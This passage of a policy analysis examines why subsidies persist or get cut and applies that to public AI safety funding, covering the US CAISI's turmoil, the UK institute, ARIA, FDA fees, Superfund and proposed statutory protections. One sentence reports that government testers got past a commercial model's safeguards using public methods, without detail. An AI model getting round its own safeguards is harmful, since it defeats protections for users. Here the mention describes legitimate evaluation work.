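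Fuel subsidies are harder to explain with Olson's theory, because the people who benefit from cheap petrol are a huge, scattered group, yet they have defeated several reforms. When Nigeria ended its petrol subsidy in January 2012, the price more than doubled overnight. Workers went on strike across the country, and within about two weeks the government restored part of the subsidy. Ecuador's government cancelled a similar reform in October 2019 after less than two weeks of protests.

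When a price doubles overnight, millions of people learn at the same moment that they have lost something, so they can protest together without belonging to any organisation. This fits Esteban and Ray's argument that large groups can be effective when each member has to do only a little. The timing of a cut therefore matters too. Before Iran raised fuel prices sharply in December 2010, it put cash into most households' bank accounts, and the increases went ahead with little unrest. People could see what they would get in return, which reduced the uncertainty that Fernandez and Rodrik describe. Inflation later eroded much of the payments' value, and fuel became cheap again.

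Nigeria's government announced the end of the subsidy again in 2016 and 2020, but it came back both times. In May 2023, when the subsidy was taking up a large part of the government's revenue, a new president declared on his first day in office that it was gone. Petrol prices more than doubled again. This time the government didn't reverse the decision despite protests, although a falling currency brought some of the subsidy back for a while. As in New Zealand, a new government acted when money was short.

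### The clean-energy credits of 2025

The US Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 is the best recent test of whether spending can create the political support that keeps it in place. It gave tax credits for clean electricity, electric cars and the factories that make batteries and solar panels. Only Democrats voted for it, but most of the factory investment companies announced was in Republican-held districts. Many supporters expected those districts' representatives to protect the jobs, and in March 2025, 21 House Republicans signed a letter defending the credits.

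Four months later, all but two House Republicans voted for the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, which cut most of the energy tax credits. The credit for new electric cars ended that September. Wind and solar projects had to begin construction by July 2026 or be running by the end of 2027 to qualify for theirs. The law also restored the immediate deduction for research and extended support for wool and mohair to 2031.

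Geographical spread was not enough to protect the credits. They were less than three years old, and companies had not yet built many of the factories they had announced. People who might have worked in those factories had no jobs to defend, and most didn't know they would have been hired. The credits were also expected to cost hundreds of billions of dollars over the decade, so cutting them helped pay for tax cuts that Republicans wanted more. Because the cuts to the credits were part of one enormous bill, a representative could save a local factory only by voting against most of the party's programme.

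Wool payments were too small to be worth cutting, which protected them. The clean energy budget was large enough to attract attention before its recipients had time to become powerful.

Some of the credits survived. Existing nuclear power stations, carbon capture projects, and wind and solar projects already under construction kept theirs, and credits for battery storage and geothermal power lasted into the 2030s. This pattern fits Coate and Morris's theory, since companies had sunk money into the nuclear stations and the projects under construction. But Republicans also liked nuclear power more than wind and solar, so the cuts don't show how much the investment alone mattered. A better test would compare Republican representatives whose districts had finished factories with those whose districts had only announcements. Their final votes were nearly unanimous, but researchers could look at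 who asked for changes while Congress was drafting the bill.

### How hard safety funding would be to remove

The theories and cases point to six features that make a subsidy hard to remove, and public funding for AI safety research has few of them.

| Feature | How it protects a subsidy | Does safety research funding have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Organised recipients | They notice a proposed cut and lobby against it | Partly. Universities and AI companies can lobby, but safety grants are a small concern for most of them |
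| Wide geographical spread | Many legislators have constituents who would lose money | Mostly no. Public institutes and their grants reach few places |
| Low visibility | Taxpayers don't notice the cost | Partly. The sums are small, but AI itself attracts a lot of attention |
| No renewal vote | The money continues unless someone acts to stop it | No in the United States, where Congress votes each year. Partly in Britain, which plans several years ahead |
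| Fixed investment | People lose money they have already spent | Little. Most of the budget pays for staff |
| Legal entitlement | Anyone who qualifies can claim, so a cut requires a change in the law | No for grants and institutes. Yes for a tax credit |

International grants may be the best way to find good projects, but they give British politicians fewer local jobs to protect. The Alignment Project's first awards went to eight countries, and researchers in Germany or Canada can't vote in a British election.

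Researchers at public institutes also have less reason to fight a cut than farmers do. A sheep farmer who loses a subsidy may have no other use for the land, but an alignment researcher who leaves the UK AI Security Institute might get a job at Anthropic at more than twice the pay. In Coate and Morris's model, the researcher's cost of switching is therefore very low, perhaps negative, so the institute's staff would pay little to keep their jobs. Yet the government would find it slow and expensive to rebuild the team, because new recruits would need security vetting and the institute would have to regain companies' trust. The staff, who could most easily defend the institute, are therefore not the ones who would lose most if it closed.

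The record so far is consistent with safety research having weak protection. Britain planned to cut its institute's annual budget and then raised it, without much resistance either time. It is a separate question whether governments should give safety research stronger legal or budgetary protection, since that would also keep useless projects going.

A tax credit for safety research would be much harder to remove than grants. It would need no annual vote if Congress or Parliament made it permanent, and few voters would notice it among the other tax reliefs. Its main recipients would be a handful of large AI developers, the kind of group Olson expects to lobby well. The developer in the earlier example, which received £24 million a year, could spend £1 million a year on lobbying to keep the credit and still gain far more than it spent, while a university team with a £450,000 grant could not.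 The credit would therefore probably last longer than any other form of subsidy, even though it is the worst at paying for new safety work.

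## Whether and how to protect safety funding from being cut

Safety funding has few of the features that make a subsidy hard to remove, so a government that wants it to last has to protect it deliberately. The American and British AI safety institutes began within days of each other in November 2023, and neither was created by statute. The British institute has grown under two governments, while the American one has kept its budget but lost much of its independence. A guaranteed budget would not have prevented that loss.

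### The American centre since 2023

The Commerce Department announced the US AI Safety Institute on 1 November 2023 and placed it inside NIST, the federal standards agency. Brookings' *A technical AI government agency plays a vital role in advancing AI* (2025) described the arrangement as temporary and urged Congress to make it permanent. By August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed to give the institute access to major new models, and before the end of the year it had published an assessment of a model from each. Institute staff got past the Anthropic model's safeguards using public methods.

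The Trump administration renamed the centre CAISI in 2025, and the testing continued. Its troubles became serious in 2026, when models became capable of carrying out cyberattacks and more officials wanted a say in how the government tested them. In April the White House removed a new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. Transformer reports that people attributed the removal partly to the administration's dislike of Anthropic. The next director, Chris Fall, resigned after about three months. Arvind Raman, the head of the parent agency, then became acting director, according to Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?* The centre took its third name that autumn, after President Trump ordered agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", an order described in ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office*.

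In June, officials including the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, told the centre to stop publishing assessments while they put a new executive order into effect. The centre kept testing models for the government. The Wall Street Journal reported the halt at the time, in an article reprinted as Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. Reports that the centre has published no assessments since August come from an Associated Press story of 8 November, which ran as ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026), but August is when members of Congress began asking why the assessments had stopped.

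In October the news site The Information reported a plan to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. Two former officials told the Associated Press in November that the White House had asked the centre's officials to report informally to one of its offices. Critics fear the administration will alter or mute findings to suit the industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and money.

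Congress provided the same $10 million a year throughout. The public now gets less for it, because developers and outside researchers can't learn from a test that stays secret.

### A bill that leaves publication optional

Representative Jay Obernolte's AI Security and Innovation Act would give the centre a basis in law, under a fourth name. The House Science Committee approved it by 29 votes to none on 25 June 2026, and AIP's *AI Security and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026) lists no action since. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that Obernolte hoped to combine it with related bills for a vote in December. If it doesn't pass before the new Congress meets in January, someone will have to reintroduce it. It would probably find support, since more than two dozen House members from both parties have joined a new AI safety caucus (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026,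 *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

The bill authorises $20 million a year for fiscal 2027 to 2032, but Congress would still have to approve the money each year. Obernolte called the sum insufficient and proposed $100 million, then withdrew the amendment. He acknowledged that nobody could yet know exactly how much the centre needs, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

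The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), as introduced in June, would not have prevented this year's events. It allows but doesn't require the director to publish evaluations, and it doesn't limit anyone's power to dismiss the director. It would also expire five years after becoming law. If Congress passed it this December, it would expire about nine months before the end of the last year it authorises money for. The committee later adopted a substitute text but described the changes as technical.

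The 2027 budget is also unfinished. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) shows a request to raise the centre's funding from $11 million to $28 million, both slightly higher than the figures usually quoted. Some of the increase would go to promoting American AI abroad, so safety work may not grow as much as the budget. The Senate's bill provides $1.1 billion for NIST as a whole, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's summary, *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*, which gives no separate figure for the centre.

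The government is running on a stopgap law until Congress agrees on 2027 funding. The law mostly repeats 2026 funding and expires on 11 December (Akin, *The Midterms Reset The FY27 Appropriations Endgame*, 2026). The White House is preparing for another stopgap that would last until 31 March (Akin, *Stuffed Agenda, Unfinished Approps*, 2026). The centre's funding will therefore probably stay near $10 million until spring. It could be lower, because the 2026 agreement, as quoted by Federal Budget IQ, gives the centre only "up to" $10 million, while NIST's AI research gets "no less than" $55 million.

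### Why the British institute has fared better

A Conservative government founded the British institute. Labour kept it after winning the 2024 election, changed "Safety" in its name to "Security", and later gave it more money. Legal protection can't explain the institute's survival, because it is part of a government department and ministers could close it without a vote in Parliament. In 2024 Labour ministers said they would make it an independent body by law, but they haven't done so.

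The budget system partly explains how the British institute could grow. A British government with a majority can plan several years of spending and expect Parliament to approve it. In the United States, the White House has asked for more than twice the centre's present budget and a committee has backed the centre unanimously, but its funding has still not changed. The British system makes cuts just as easy, though, so it doesn't explain why ministers wanted the institute to grow.

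The institute's political connections probably matter more. Its chief technology officer also advises the prime minister on AI, and its interim director came from GCHQ, Britain's communications intelligence agency, according to Transformer. The institute works with Britain's cybersecurity agency, whereas in Washington, security officials and the Commerce Department have competed for control of testing.

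The two governments also have different amounts at stake. Most leading developers are American, and a bad test result in Washington can delay a product or block its export. That gives companies, investors and officials strong reasons to want control of the tests. A British report of a fault in an American model threatens few British jobs. If this is the main reason for the difference, the British institute's independence hasn't yet come under serious pressure. It would if the institute found a serious fault in a model from a British company, or from a company about to build a large data centre in Britain.

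### What secure funding buys

Long projects lose much of their value if funders might cancel them partway through. Suppose a five-year project costs £10 million a year and produces a benefit of £80 million, but only if the team finishes. With secure funding, its net benefit is £30 million. If there is a one-in-five chance of cancellation at each of the four annual renewals, the team has a 41% chance of finishing. The expected cost is then about £34 million and the expected benefit about £33 million, so the government shouldn't start the project.

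Some evidence from biology suggests that longer-term funding leads to more influential research. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) compares scientists funded by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, an American charity, with similarly accomplished scientists on ordinary government grants. The institute funds people instead of projects, reviews them after about five years, and gives those it drops time to wind down. Its scientists produced many more highly cited papers, but also more flops. They had both more time and more freedom, so the study can't show how much each contributed.

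Sudden changes in funding also hurt careers. Congress doubled the budget of the National Institutes of Health between 1998 and 2003, then let it stagnate. Universities had hired and trained people for a boom that ended, and the share of applications that won grants fell from about a third to about a fifth within a few years. This supports steady growth, which isn't quite the same as a guarantee, because protecting a sudden large increase would only delay the problem.

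A credible promise of continued funding also makes other spending cheaper. A university may not build a secure laboratory for testing dangerous models if its grants could stop in a year, and researchers may want higher pay to take an insecure post. The argument for protecting funding is strongest for bodies that test companies' models, because officials who could lose their budget next year for publishing an awkward result have a reason to soften it.

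### What it can waste

AI changes so fast that a funding guarantee can last longer than the work it protects stays useful. Suppose a fifth of the remaining useful projects become outdated each year. If a government keeps funding the same projects for ten years, only about 45% of its money pays for useful work, and about 13% in the final year. The rate is invented, but it may not be too high, given how quickly the control of AI agents went from a neglected topic to routine work at Anthropic.

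Protecting safety funding also fixes its amount, and nobody knows how to choose the right one. If Congress had guaranteed $10 million a year in 2024, it might now regard the matter as settled. A government that guaranteed hundreds of billions based on Jones's model would find it much harder to change the amount in response to the error in the units.

Another objection is that every guarantee limits the next government's choices, and voters who think the danger is exaggerated are entitled to elect a government that spends less on it. This seems decisive against permanent funding, but it has less force against a five-year guarantee, since governments sign longer contracts than that for roads and warships.

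### Laws that protect a body or a budget

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds risky research, has unusually strong legal protection. The 2022 Act that created it prevents ministers from using their power to dissolve it for ten years. One of its programmes, Safeguarded AI, has £59 million to develop AI systems whose safety people can check by mathematical proof. A company would be unlikely to fund such long-term, uncertain work. ARIA hires programme directors for limited terms and lets them stop disappointing projects, so the law protects the agency but not the particular research it funds.

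The law doesn't guarantee ARIA any money. A hostile minister could leave it open with a tiny budget, and Parliament could pass another Act to abolish it before the ten years are up. ARIA survived the change of government in 2024, but so did the AI Security Institute, which has no such legal protection, so ARIA's survival is weak evidence that the ten-year rule works.

Creating an office by law does not guarantee its funding. Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment in 1972 to advise it on science. The office cost about $22 million a year in the 1990s. It closed in 1995 after a new Republican majority stopped funding it, although Congress never repealed the law that created it.

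Putting the amount of safety funding into law doesn't protect it from being cut. A 2015 British Act required the government to spend 0.7% of national income on foreign aid. The government cut aid to 0.5% in 2021 without repealing the Act, because a minister who misses the target only has to explain why to Parliament, and courts can't enforce the target. A target for safety research would probably have the same weakness, since few governments would let judges set their budgets.

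### Budgets for several years

Multi-year budgets are easier to obtain, because finance ministries already use them. In 2010 the British government promised to protect its science budget at £4.6 billion a year for four years while cutting many other programmes. It kept the promise in cash terms, so inflation reduced what the money could buy. The promise also left out most spending on buildings and equipment, which the government cut heavily at first. A safety budget with the same gap might cover researchers' salaries but not their computing.

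These plans aren't binding. The government raised the AI Security Institute's planned budget after only a year, and it could also lower a planned budget partway through.

Congress rarely funds programmes for several years at once, but it can approve money a year ahead, as it has for veterans' medical care since 2009. When much of the federal government shut down in October 2013, veterans' hospitals stayed open, while the Department of Veterans Affairs' benefits offices, which were not funded in advance, sent thousands of staff home. Advance funding would also have kept the AI centre's staff at work through a shutdown or a late budget, though it would have protected them for only one extra year.

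### Drug-review fees that expire every five years

American drug companies pay the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to review new medicines, and these fees cover about two-thirds of the cost. Congress introduced the fees in 1992, when reviews often took more than two years. It has renewed them every five years since, and the current law runs until September 2027. A company now pays more than $4 million for a full application, and the FDA aims to finish a standard review in ten months.

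The law also stops Congress from replacing its own funding with fees, because the FDA can collect the fees only if that funding stays above a minimum that rises with inflation. A levy for AI safety should include the same condition.

Renewal has worked because the companies that pay the fees also want it. Without the fees, the FDA would have to lay off reviewers and new drugs would reach the market later. The companies' support gives them influence over the terms, which they negotiate with the FDA before each renewal. Those terms include deadlines for reviewing drugs. Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn found in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008) that drugs approved shortly before a deadline were more likely to run into safety problems later, which suggests that reviewers were rushing. The FDA disputed their data.

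These fees work for drugs because a company can't sell a new drug in the United States until the FDA approves it, whereas an AI developer can release a model without asking the centre. Under Obernolte's bill, agreements with developers would remain voluntary, so a company that disliked the fee could stop taking part. A few developers would also pay most of the money, and each would have more influence over the centre than a single drug company has over the FDA. Fees could fund the centre's tests only if Congress first made testing compulsory.

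### The Superfund tax

Congress created the Superfund programme in 1980 to clean up abandoned toxic waste sites, and paid for it mainly with taxes on crude oil and chemicals. A later tax on large companies' profits added to the fund. Congress let all these taxes expire at the end of 1995, although hundreds of sites still needed work.

The fund drew on its savings for a few years, then depended increasingly on general taxation. The government finished work at more than 80 sites a year in the late 1990s and about 40 a year by 2003, partly because the remaining sites were larger and harder to clean. Congress brought back the chemical taxes in July 2022 and the oil tax in January 2023, after a gap of more than 26 years.

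When the money returned, Congress gave the programme less from general revenue. It cut the annual appropriation from about $1.3 billion to $540 million for fiscal 2024 because it expected the revived taxes to fill the gap. The same could happen with an AI levy. If a levy raised $100 million for safety research and Congress then cut the National Science Foundation's AI budget by $100 million, developers would be paying for research that taxpayers used to fund, and the total amount of research would not increase.

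Drug-review fees and Superfund taxes both had expiry dates, but only the fees were renewed without a gap. The difference seems to be that drug companies wanted the fees renewed because they get faster reviews in return. Oil and chemical companies got little in return for the taxes, and the people living near waste sites were too scattered to make Congress act. A general levy on AI developers would resemble the Superfund taxes, so an expiry date would put it at great risk. A charge for a test that customers or insurers insist on would be more likely to be renewed.

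### Endowments

An endowment is a sum that a body invests and spends over time. In 2011 the British government gave £125 million to start the Education Endowment Foundation, a charity that tests ways of teaching poorer children and had to spend the money within about 15 years. The foundation pays independent researchers to run trials and publishes the results even when a popular programme achieves nothing. The government gave it another £137 million in 2022, so it evidently kept official support despite publishing unwelcome findings.

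An endowment suits a body that has to report bad news, because ministers can't cut off money they have already handed over, but it is expensive at the start. If investments return 4% a year after inflation, an endowment needs £1.5 billion to pay out £60 million a year for ever, or about £490 million to pay out the same amount for ten years and then close.

The shorter version makes more sense for AI safety. If the greatest danger comes in the next decade or two, a permanent endowment would save most of its money for a time when it is less useful. The main drawback of either version is that the government gives up control, so nobody can easily move the money if the trustees spend it badly. A government could limit that risk by endowing one small body that checks and publishes tests, and funding everything else through ordinary budgets.

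### Protecting the total but not the recipients

A government can guarantee total safety funding for several years but make recipients compete for it repeatedly, since the arguments for secure funding mostly concern the field as a whole and those against it mostly concern particular projects.

If four-year grants start at different times, a quarter of the money can be reassigned each year. Assuming, as before, that a fifth of the useful work becomes outdated each year, about 74% of the money pays for useful work at any time, compared with 45% under the ten-year guarantee. One-year grants would do better on this measure, but they are too short to train a doctoral student or finish a long experiment. They would also require applications every year. Applicants may have spent roughly 18 research-years on the Alignment Project's first round, which would be a lot of research time to lose annually.

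The public institutes can't easily compete in this way, because a rival would need vetted staff and the same agreements with developers. The government could instead make research topics compete for funding, by requiring each institute's director to drop the least useful tenth of the work each year and open that money to proposals from inside and outside the institute.

An independent review should take place before the guarantee ends. The reviewers should receive none of the money and should answer questions set at the start. They could check whether developers changed their models because of the institute's findings, and how many rejected projects went ahead without a grant.

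The programme should end unless legislators renew it. The usual sunset clause cuts funding to zero on a fixed date, so anyone who can delay the vote can end the programme. The Superfund taxes lapsed because Congress did not renew them. A better clause would let the programme continue at half its budget for one more year and then close it. Existing teams could finish their work, and a good programme would be less likely to end just because legislators ran out of time to vote.

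### What the law would have to contain

A law of this kind would differ from the House bill on most points:

| Subject | House bill as introduced | A law that protects the work |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Permission for $20 million a year, which Congress must still vote annually | A minimum for five years that rises with pay and prices, voted at least a year ahead |
| Director | The Commerce Department appoints one within three months | A fixed five-year term, with dismissal only for stated reasons |
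| Results | The director may publish them | The centre must publish them within 60 days, or give Congress a written security reason for delay |
| Recipients | No rule | Every grant ends within four years and its holder must compete again |
| Review | An annual report from the Commerce Secretary | An independent review in the fourth year |
| Ending | Everything ends after five years | Half the budget for a sixth year, then closure |

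Some of these protections might fail in practice. In 2020 the Supreme Court struck down a rule that limited the president's power to dismiss the head of the consumer finance agency, and a president might challenge the director's fixed term on similar grounds. A president can also avoid spending money that Congress has approved. In August 2025 the administration asked Congress to cancel about $4.9 billion of foreign aid so late in the financial year that the money was due to expire before Congress had to respond. Akin expects leading Democrats to insist that the 2027 spending bills limit this practice, known as a pocket rescission.

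The centre could also receive all the money it was promised but spend it on promoting American AI, while officials still called this safety work. To prevent that, the law would need to define what the money is for, and the reviewers would have to check samples of the work against that definition.

The duty to publish may be the most valuable part for its cost. Congress could pass it separately, without settling how much money the centre needs. It would need an exception for findings that could help someone build a weapon, and officials would be tempted to stretch it. But they would have to justify each delay to a committee in writing, whereas this year they stopped all publication with a private instruction. Grants to universities would add protection, because the White House can't stop a professor from publishing as easily as it can stop its own staff.
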